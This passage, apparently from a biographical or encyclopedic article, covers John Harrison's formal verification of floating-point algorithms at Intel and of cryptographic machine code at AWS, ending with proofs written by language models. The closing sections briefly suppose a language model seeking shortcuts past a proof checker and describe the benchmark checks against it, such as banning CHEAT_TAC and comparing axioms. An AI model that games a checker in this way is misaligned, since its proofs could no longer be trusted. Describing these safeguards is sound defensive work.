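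How much the difference matters depends on b. If b is scaled to a whole number m between 2^(p−1) and 2^p, rounding y can add a relative error of up to m/2^(2p). The permitted total is 2^p/2^(2p), which leaves (2^p − m)/2^(2p) for all the errors made before rounding. When m is at its smallest, half of the allowance remains. When every binary digit of b is 1, m is 2^p − 1 and almost nothing remains. A program whose error before rounding is at most d/2^(2p) can therefore fail to meet the limit only for the d largest values of m.

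A designer can therefore compute y less carefully and check the d awkward cases one by one. For a program that handles two single-precision divisions at once, d was 165, and HOL Light confirmed by calculation that y was accurate enough in every case. In a talk with the same title as his paper, Harrison (2000) reported that this program took 31 clock cycles on Itanium, compared with 40 for an earlier one that followed Markstein's original theorems. Further analysis, which Harrison did not formalize, suggested that the new program's y is incorrectly rounded in exactly twelve cases, so the original theorems could not have justified the program.

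In a later overview, Harrison called this discovery "particularly gratifying". It could have been made without a computer, since Markstein's own proof already contained the better theorem. But formalizing a proof forces a person to see where each assumption is used, and people reading Markstein's proof on paper had little reason to check this.

Harrison also wrote a paper with Marius Cornea, Cristina Iordache and Markstein on integer division, which on Itanium is built around a floating-point division.

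### Square roots and sines

Harrison (2003) describes the proof of a square-root program for Itanium. The program must round √a correctly, to within half an ulp. It must also work in the other rounding modes, such as always rounding down, and correctly report whether the result is exact.

The program ends by rounding a value S that is very close to √a. S and √a round to the same number unless a midpoint between neighbouring floating-point numbers lies between them, so it is enough to show that S is always closer to √a than any midpoint is. Square roots of floating-point numbers cannot come arbitrarily close to a midpoint, but the relative distance can be as small as about 1/2^(2p+2). Fused multiply-add makes it easy to get an error slightly above 1/2^(2p), which is not quite small enough.

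Harrison closed this gap with a method of Cornea's. Only a fairly small number of inputs have square roots so close to a midpoint that the general argument fails. To find them, scale the problem so that the floating-point numbers and the midpoints between them become whole numbers k. The input becomes 2^(p+1) or 2^(p+2) times a whole number m. Its root is very close to k only if an equation such as

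2^(p+1)·m = k² + d

holds for some small whole number d.

Harrison programmed HOL Light to find every solution by reasoning about odd and even numbers. In single precision, where p = 24, the equation for d = −7 is 2^25·m = k² − 7. The left side is even, so k must be odd and can be written as 2j + 1. Substituting this and halving both sides gives 2^24·m = 2j² + 2j − 3. The left side is even and the right side is odd, so this d has no solutions and produces no hard cases. Where solutions exist, HOL Light runs the square-root program on each one. These inputs also make good tests for a real chip, because a very small error can make it round the wrong way.

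Some division programs did not need this extra search. If a single-precision quotient is not a floating-point number or a midpoint between two adjacent ones, its relative distance from every such number and midpoint is at least 2^−50. One of Intel's programs worked internally with more digits and had an error of at most 2^−52 before the final rounding, so it rounded correctly.

Programs that compute only reciprocals had their own hard cases. After scaling, these are numbers that divide exactly into a number very close to a power of two, so finding them means factoring integers of 49 to 227 bits. Harrison factored these integers with PARI/GP, a number theory program. He then used HOL Light to prove that the factors were prime, much as he had used it to check Maple's answers in his Cambridge work.

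The specification for sine and cosine limits the error in ulps, as it did for the exponential function. In *Formal verification of floating point trigonometric functions* (2000), Harrison verified the versions that let Itanium run programs written for Intel's older processors. The algorithm first writes the input x as N(π/2) + r, where N is an integer and |r| is at most π/4. It then evaluates a polynomial that approximates sin(r) or cos(r) and changes the sign if necessary.

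Finding r accurately is the difficult part. The number 355 is almost exactly 226 times π/2, and the true remainder is about 0.0000301. A program that took π to be 3.14159 would get 0.00033, about eleven times the true value, and its value for sin(355) would be wrong by the same factor. To rule out such errors, Harrison had to prove a limit on how close any floating-point number can come to a multiple of π/2. The proof used diophantine approximation, the branch of number theory that studies how well fractions can approximate other numbers.

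The designers choose the polynomial's coefficients numerically to make the largest error as small as possible. These coefficients differ from those of the familiar series for sine, so that series' simple error formula doesn't apply to the polynomial, and the proof has to bound the error another way.

Each operation adds a rounding error, and a proof may have to track hundreds of them. Harrison wrote HOL Light procedures to do this, but the error bounds they produced were crude. For example, if |ε| is at most 2^−24, a person can see that (1 + ε)(1 − ε) differs from 1 by at most 2^−48, but the procedure would give a bound slightly above 2^−23. The lost precision usually did not matter, and Harrison intervened when it did.

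### The disputed ulp and the new standard

An error limit in ulps is precise only if everyone agrees what an ulp is. Definitions can disagree near powers of two, where the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles. A machine with three binary digits can store 4, 5, 6 and 7, then 8, 10, 12 and 14. Suppose the exact answer is 7 and the machine returns 8. David Goldberg, whose introduction to floating-point arithmetic is a standard reference, measured error using the exponent of the computed result. The gap above 8 is 2, so by his measure the error is half an ulp, although one would expect it to be one ulp because 7 and 8 are neighbours.

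William Kahan, a leading designer of IEEE 754, defined an ulp as the gap between the two floating-point numbers nearest to the exact answer. Suppose the exact answer is 8.4 and the floating-point numbers around it are 7, 8 and 10. The nearest two are 7 and 8, so an ulp is 1. Returning 8 is then an error of 0.4 ulp, although 0.2 seems more natural because 8.4 lies between 8 and 10. Correctly rounding up to 10 gives an error of 1.6 ulps, which exceeds a bound of one ulp. In his division proofs, Harrison used the gap between the closest floating-point numbers on either side of the exact answer. Here those are 8 and 10, so an ulp is 2 and the two errors become 0.2 and 0.8 ulp.

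The IEEE 754 floating-point standard was revised during Harrison's time at Intel. Zimmermann (2006), in *IEEE 754 Revision*, reports that work started in 2001, with monthly meetings in the San Francisco Bay Area between academics and manufacturers such as IBM, Intel, AMD and Apple. The draft added decimal formats, fused multiply-add and a section on transcendental functions to the 1985 version. According to his home page, Harrison contributed to the revision, and IEEE (2008) lists him among the participants, along with Cornea and Kahan. The list gives only names, so it is unclear which changes he influenced.

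### Division one digit at a time

Near the end of his time at Intel, Harrison worked on a different family of algorithms, which produce the answer digit by digit, as in long division. *Digit Serial Methods with Applications to Division and Square Root* (2017), which he wrote with Ferguson, Bingham, Levent Erkök and Joe Leslie-Hurd, analyses these algorithms in general.

A chip can divide in base 128 instead of base 10 and get seven bits of the quotient at a time. It can choose each digit by multiplying the current remainder by a rough reciprocal of the divisor and taking a nearby whole number, which avoids the division needed to choose the digit exactly. The digit may be slightly wrong, but digits can be negative, so the next one can correct the error. In decimal, for instance, 0.28 could come out as three tenths minus two hundredths.

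The designer needs to know how far wrong the digits can go. Let T be the part of the answer still missing, scaled up at each step so that in base β the next digit is close to βT. If the reciprocal has a relative error of at most Σ, and the choice of whole number is off by at most Ω, then the size of the next T is at most

βΣ|T| + Ω.

With β = 128, Σ = 1/512 and Ω = 5/8, this is |T|/4 + 5/8. Starting from 1, the limit falls to 0.875, then to 0.844, and settles near 0.833. So every digit after the first is smaller than 128, and the chip can append each one without a long chain of carries.

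Square roots have an additional source of error. With the same settings, the limit on T rises to 1.376 after two digits, and the third digit could reach 177. Ferguson and colleagues found that using base 32 for only the second digit brings the later digits back into range. HOL Light checked the general theorem and its application to both operations.

The team published the HOL Light script with the paper. This was unusual for Harrison's Intel work, which he says was "internal and never made public". Anyone could download Intel's recommended division programs, but not the proofs, so outsiders can follow the arguments in his papers but cannot rerun the proofs. They also cannot judge how many errors the proofs prevented. In his overview, Harrison mentions that the work found bugs but does not describe any.

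## Amazon Web Services since 2018: verified cryptography and AI-written proofs

Around 2018 Harrison joined the Automated Reasoning Group at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, where his work shifted from arithmetic on rounded real numbers to exact integer arithmetic. Public-key cryptography, which lets two computers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, depends on arithmetic with integers of hundreds or thousands of bits. A 64-bit processor has to handle such an integer, or bignum, as a row of 64-bit words, much as people do long multiplication digit by digit. The results must be exact, so the proofs don't measure rounding error in ulps, but they still have to establish bounds to show that each sum or product fits in the space the code provides for it.

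Carries are a common source of mistakes. One of Harrison's motivating examples is Filippo Valsorda's *Squeezing a Key Through a Carry Bit*, a 2018 attack that recovered private keys by exploiting a single mishandled carry in the Go language's elliptic-curve code. Random tests can easily miss such a bug because very few inputs trigger the carry.

In a 2025 talk, Harrison compared his jobs at Intel and Amazon. In both, he started out largely ignorant of the subject and found that much of it was folklore. But floating-point verification was fairly new when he took it up, whereas "everyone and their dog" was already verifying cryptography in 2018. This time he also published the proofs, as part of s2n-bignum, an open-source library of machine code for x86 and Arm processors in which each function has a HOL Light proof. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato,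 Mohamed and colleagues, including Harrison, 2025) reports that the library has 615 routines and 860,000 lines of proof.

### From machine code to algebra

Some verified-cryptography projects, such as HACL* and Jasmin, build verification into the way programmers write and compile the code. In s2n-bignum, a programmer can produce machine code by any means, and a separate proof in HOL Light then establishes a theorem about the resulting bytes. Nobody has to trust a compiler, and the method works for code tuned by hand for speed. It takes much more work, however, because the proofs deal with individual registers and memory addresses.

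The proofs use a model of the processor whose state consists of the contents of the registers, flags and memory. Each instruction is defined as a relation between the state before it and the state after it. An addition, for example, puts the sum in a register and sets the carry flag if the sum does not fit. Some x86 instructions leave certain flags undefined, so the model allows those flags to take any value, and the proof has to cover every possible value.

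Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster* uses 256-bit multiplication as an example. The specification has three parts:

- **Precondition:** the function's machine code is in memory and the processor is about to run it. The function has received three addresses, z, x and y. The four words at x represent a number a, and the four words at y represent a number b.
- **Postcondition:** the eight words at z represent a × b.
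- **Frame condition:** nothing else has changed, apart from registers and flags that any function may overwrite.

The theorem is that from every state satisfying the precondition, the processor eventually reaches one that satisfies the other two conditions.

To prove it, HOL Light runs the code symbolically, with letters in place of numbers. Harrison (2024), in *The s2n-bignum library of formally verified ECC software*, goes through a larger case, a 384-bit multiplication that takes 132 instructions. When the code multiplies the words x₀ and y₀, HOL Light records that the high half h and low half l of the result satisfy

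2⁶⁴·h + l = x₀·y₀.

It records a similar equation for every addition and its carry. After the last instruction, the rest of the proof no longer involves the processor and only has to show that the twelve output words, each multiplied by the right power of 2⁶⁴, add up to a × b.

This follows by algebra from the recorded equations once HOL Light has proved that the carries the code ignores are always zero. For instance, a product of two words plus a third word is at most (2⁶⁴ − 1)² + (2⁶⁴ − 1), which is less than 2¹²⁸, so it fits in two words. For longer programs, the user adds intermediate assertions, each serving as the postcondition of the code before it and the precondition of the code after it.

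### Inverses

RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography work with remainders modulo a large number m, usually odd. Dividing by m to find a remainder is slow, so programmers often use Montgomery multiplication, which adds a multiple of m that makes the last digit zero and then drops that digit. For example, in decimal with m = 7, adding 4 × 7 to 52 gives 80, and dropping the zero leaves 8. Dropping the zero also divides the number by 10, modulo 7, so the method stores all numbers in a scaled form to compensate.

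Finding the 4 requires a number x for which 7x ends in 9, or 7x ≡ −1 modulo 10. Here x is 7, and the last digit of 2 × 7 is 4. On a 64-bit processor a "digit" is a whole word, so for an odd number a the code needs the negated inverse of a, an x with ax ≡ −1 modulo 2⁶⁴.

The s2n-bignum function starts with a guess, which Harrison writes in the programming language C:

```
x = (a - (a<<2)) ^ 2
```

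Here a<<2 is 4a, and ^ means exclusive-or, so "^ 2" flips the second-lowest bit. For a = 3, the bracket is −9 and the flip gives −11. Since 3 × (−11) = −33, which is −1 minus 32, the guess is correct to 5 bits. Harrison calls the formula "magic", and its guess is correct to 5 bits for every odd a.

The function then improves the guess:

e = ax + 1
y = ex + x

With x = −11, e is −32 and y is 352 − 11 = 341. Now 3 × 341 = 1023, one less than 2¹⁰, so y is correct to 10 bits. Further steps give 20 and 40 bits, and the fourth goes past 64. The general proof is short. If ax = 2ᵏn − 1, then e = 2ᵏn, and

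ay = (2ᵏn − 1)(2ᵏn + 1) = 2²ᵏn² − 1.

The method is known as Hensel lifting. Newton's method, which Harrison had verified for division at Intel, uses nearly the same formula, y' = y + y(1 − ay). Both double the number of correct digits at each step, but Newton's method finds them from the left and Hensel lifting from the right. Working from the right suits cryptography because the code may have to hide even the position of a number's leading bit.

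Elliptic-curve code also needs inverses modulo large primes. It can get them from a greatest common divisor algorithm that keeps track of how it combined its two inputs. The usual binary algorithm repeatedly compares two large numbers, which is awkward to do without revealing something about them. Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang's divstep algorithm replaces the comparison with a small counter δ. For an odd n and any m, one step turns (δ, n, m) into

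- (1 − δ, m, (m − n)/2) if δ > 0 and m is odd
- (1 + δ, n, (m + n)/2) if δ ≤ 0 and m is odd
- (1 + δ, n, m/2) if m is even

Starting from (1, 5, 3), the steps give (0, 3, −1), (1, 3, 1), (0, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 0). The last number is zero, so the middle one is the greatest common divisor, apart from a possible minus sign. Extra steps leave both numbers unchanged, so the code can run a fixed number of steps for every input, provided that number is always enough.

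Proving the bound on divstep iterations is much harder than proving the one for the usual algorithm. Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who co-invented divstep, learned HOL Light and proved the bound himself. AWS (2024) acknowledges his proof and estimates the total work of implementing and integrating two elliptic-curve schemes, X25519 and Ed25519, at one person-year.

### Faster RSA signatures

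An RSA signature requires raising a number to a very large power, which takes thousands of multiplications. Amazon's Arm-based server chip, Graviton2, can complete about ten 64-bit additions in the time of one multiplication. Juneyoung Lee, Hanno Becker and Harrison therefore used Karatsuba's method, which replaces some multiplications with additions. Multiplying 23 by 41 normally takes four products of digits, but Karatsuba's method needs three: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25. The middle term is 25 − 8 − 3 = 14, so the answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943.

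The team also moved some multiplications to the chip's vector units, which can run alongside the ordinary multiplier. A script generated different ways of dividing the work and timed them. Signatures per second rose from 299 to 541 for 2,048-bit keys, from 95 to 127 for 3,072-bit keys and from 42 to 81 for 4,096-bit keys. The 3,072-bit keys gained least, partly because the team used Karatsuba's method only for sizes that are powers of two. Amazon's *Isabelle/HOL* credits Harrison with the improvement and does not mention Lee or Becker, although the three wrote the original account together.

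The speed came from the new code, and verification made it safer to deploy code that complicated. The need for verification also limited the speed. SLOTHY, a program that reorders instructions automatically, would have raised the two larger speed-ups to between 95% and 120%, but the team could not yet verify its output easily enough. By October 2024, Harrison had reported a verified, SLOTHY-ordered version of X25519 that ran 12% faster than the hand-optimized code it started from.

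### Constant-time code

A function can return the right answer and still leak a secret through its running time. Mazzucato and colleagues describe a program that compares a secret key with other data byte by byte and stops at the first difference. An attacker who can time it learns how many initial bytes were right, and can find an n-byte key one byte at a time in at most 256n guesses instead of 256ⁿ. A constant-time version always checks every byte and records whether any differed.

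The same idea removes other decisions that depend on secrets. The instruction "if n ≥ p, subtract p from n" can become

```
b = (n < p) - 1;
n = n - (p & b);
```

In C, n < p is 1 or 0, so b is 0 or −1. In binary, −1 is all ones, so p & b is either 0 or p. The processor runs the same instructions in both cases. A compiler might optimize this back into a branch, which is another reason Harrison writes machine code directly.

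For years the library's programmers relied on avoiding instructions such as division, whose timing can depend on the data, and on measuring whether functions ran faster on inputs with few 1 bits. In his 2024 talk Harrison said that the constant-time property was "not yet proved formally". An ordinary specification is about one run of a program, but this property involves comparing two runs with different secrets. Mazzucato and colleagues built a logic in HOL Light for such comparisons and proved the property for several routines, including modular inversion. The logic can also show that a fast routine gives the same results as a slower one that is easier to verify.

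According to Harrison's 2026 document on soundness in the s2n-bignum repository, the formal proofs were introduced in late 2025 and cover every function that AWS-LC, Amazon's main cryptographic library, uses. For each function, a HOL Light proof shows that the sequence of instructions and the memory addresses do not depend on secrets, that the code uses no instruction known to have variable timing, and that the function stays within its permitted memory. The one deliberate exception to constant timing, a function with VARIABLE_TIME in its name, produces random-looking numbers by discarding unsuitable candidates, so its running time depends on how many it discards.

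The theorem cannot guarantee how long the hardware takes to execute each instruction. Recent Arm and Intel processors have modes in which some instructions are meant to take the same time whatever data they process, but AMD has no equivalent. Processors also adjust their speed to the power they use, so differences in power consumption can become differences in timing, which an attack called Hertzbleed exploits.

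### Post-quantum cryptography and AES-XTS

A large enough quantum computer could use Peter Shor's algorithm to break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Attackers can already store encrypted messages to decrypt once such a computer exists. In 2024 the US standards institute NIST published two replacements, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Amazon says the Automated Reasoning Group, AWS's cryptography team and open-source developers collaborated on ML-KEM.

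The resulting code, mlkem-native, runs 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as the previous implementation on Graviton processors and 1.5 to 2 times as fast on x86, according to *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, a talk abstract by Kostic, Becker and colleagues, including Harrison. SLOTHY ordered the Arm instructions, and HOL Light verified the result. For the parts in C, the tool CBMC shows that they use memory and data types safely, but not that they compute the right answer. In slides for the talk, Kostic and Chapman (2026) count 36 HOL Light proofs for ML-KEM and 27 for ML-DSA.

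In March 2026 Amazon announced that it had verified AES-XTS, an encryption method based on the standard AES cipher. AES encrypts 16-byte blocks, and AES-XTS extends it to data of any length from 16 bytes to 16 megabytes, with special steps when the last block is incomplete. Amazon's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes Arm code that handles five blocks at once and was so complex that manual review could not guarantee it was correct.

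These additions also make the specifications harder to check. It is easy to see that "a × b" is the right specification for multiplication, but the specification for SHA-3, the hash function that ML-KEM uses, looks more like a program and could contain a mistake.

### What the proofs assume

Even a mathematical specification can leave a choice open. The standard for Ed25519 signatures allows two equations for checking a signature, and most software uses a third. All three give the same result for well-formed signatures but can give different results for unusual ones, so anyone proving a signature checker correct first has to decide which equation counts as correct.

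Engineers wrote the processor models by hand from the manufacturers' manuals. To find mistakes, they run random instructions in the model and on real hardware, for 30 minutes on eight processor cores every time the automated tests run. The models leave out speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions that may turn out not to be needed, so the theorems don't rule out attacks such as Spectre that exploit it. The theorems also don't cover physical faults.

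Other gaps lie between s2n-bignum and the software that uses it. Some functions are correct only for inputs smaller than the modulus, which the calling program has to ensure. Another project may assemble the source code with its own tools, and nothing systematically checks that it gets the same bytes that HOL Light verified. For mlkem-native, people connected the HOL Light theorems to the CBMC checks by hand, so there is no single machine-checked proof from the C functions down to the processor.

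None of the theorems concerns the strength of a cipher. A proof about RSA code shows that the code computes the right power, not that factoring large numbers is hard. Cryptographers believe that ML-KEM resists quantum computers, but the HOL Light proofs about its code would remain true even if someone found a way to break it.

### Proofs by language models

Harrison's colleagues now use language models to write some of these proofs. But Kostic and Chapman report that people wrote all the ML-KEM proofs by hand and used AI to improve the documentation of HOL Light's commands. In the abstract that lists Harrison as an author, the team also says it used this documentation to help AI suggest proof strategies, and let AI tidy up code while relying on the proofs to catch mistakes.

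The larger change came with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. ML-DSA resembles ML-KEM but has larger numbers and some different algorithms. The engineers gave Claude the ML-KEM code for the number theoretic transform, a technique for multiplying polynomials quickly, along with its proof and the corresponding ML-DSA code. Claude drafted the ML-DSA proof, and a person corrected it with Claude's help. The proofs for the transform and its inverse took two weeks. For another algorithm, whose ML-KEM proof was 2,800 lines long, the engineers let Claude run HOL Light itself and finished in a week, with a person still guiding it. Kostic and Chapman do not say how long comparable proofs took by hand, so it is unclear how much time this saved.

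In February 2026 Bernstein (2026) pointed to an addition to Harrison's HOL Light repository in which a language model had translated proofs from mathematics textbooks. He named neither the model nor the person who made the addition. It could have been Harrison, who has worked with Claude Code on at least one other HOL Light proof.

Bernstein connects this use of AI with people's confidence in proof checkers. Harrison's soundness document defends HOL Light's reliability on the assumption that "proof engineers are not adversarial", which may not hold for a language model looking for shortcuts.

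A benchmark that Harrison co-wrote takes precautions against such shortcuts. Rao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *S2N-BIGNUM-BENCH*, turned theorems from s2n-bignum into 2,284 problems. Harrison and his two Amazon co-authors did this work independently of their jobs there. Each problem gives a statement and asks for a proof that HOL Light accepts within a time limit:

| Type of problem | Number |
| --- | --- |
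| Correctness of whole routines or parts of them | 859 |
| General supporting facts | 562 |
| Facts about processor states | 552 |
| Facts about strings of bits | 311 |

An easy problem is to prove that "p or not q" equals "not (not p and q)" for machine words, and the proof takes two commands. The hardest proofs in the library take hours just to check.

HOL Light has a command, CHEAT_TAC, that accepts any goal without proof, and a function that adds new axioms. The benchmark forbids both and compares HOL Light's list of axioms before and after each attempt. Because HOL Light proofs are OCaml code, a submission could contain other instructions. To prevent this, a parser checks that each submission is exactly one valid expression.

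OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex solved 4.4% of the problems at medium effort and 5.3%, about 120 problems, at high effort. Other systems had by then solved nearly all of PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, but the gap is not evidence that verifying code is that much harder, because GPT-5.3-Codex had one attempt at each problem and could not run HOL Light. Its prompt contained only the statement and one worked example, so it apparently never saw the machine code that many of the statements are about. Claude had far more help with ML-DSA. Rao and colleagues call their result an initial baseline, and newer models have since replaced the one they tested.

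The benchmark could also overstate a model's ability, since the original proofs are public and may be in the model's training data. Rao and colleagues try to disguise the statements by spelling out the type of every expression. This works for only about 70% of the statements, because HOL Light cannot always read back what it prints. The disguise also leaves the mathematics unchanged, so a model might still recognize a theorem.

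### Harrison on AI

Harrison has said little publicly about AI on his own. His 2025 talk mentions machine learning once, as a reason for new interest in floating-point formats with very few digits. The description of the 2019 AWS Podcast episode *Automated Reasoning in the Cloud with John Harrison* lists Intel, his work at Amazon, HOL Light and his book as topics, and does not mention AI. The abstract and the benchmark paper cover AI in more detail, but he wrote both with others, and both are about using language models to produce proofs.

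Harrison appears to have made no public statement about AI risk or alignment. Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning work and interviewed Harrison for the podcast, is more outspoken about AI. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (All Things Distributed, 2026), Cook argues that theorem provers and language models complement each other. Harrison's joint papers are compatible with that view, but he has not published a general argument for it.
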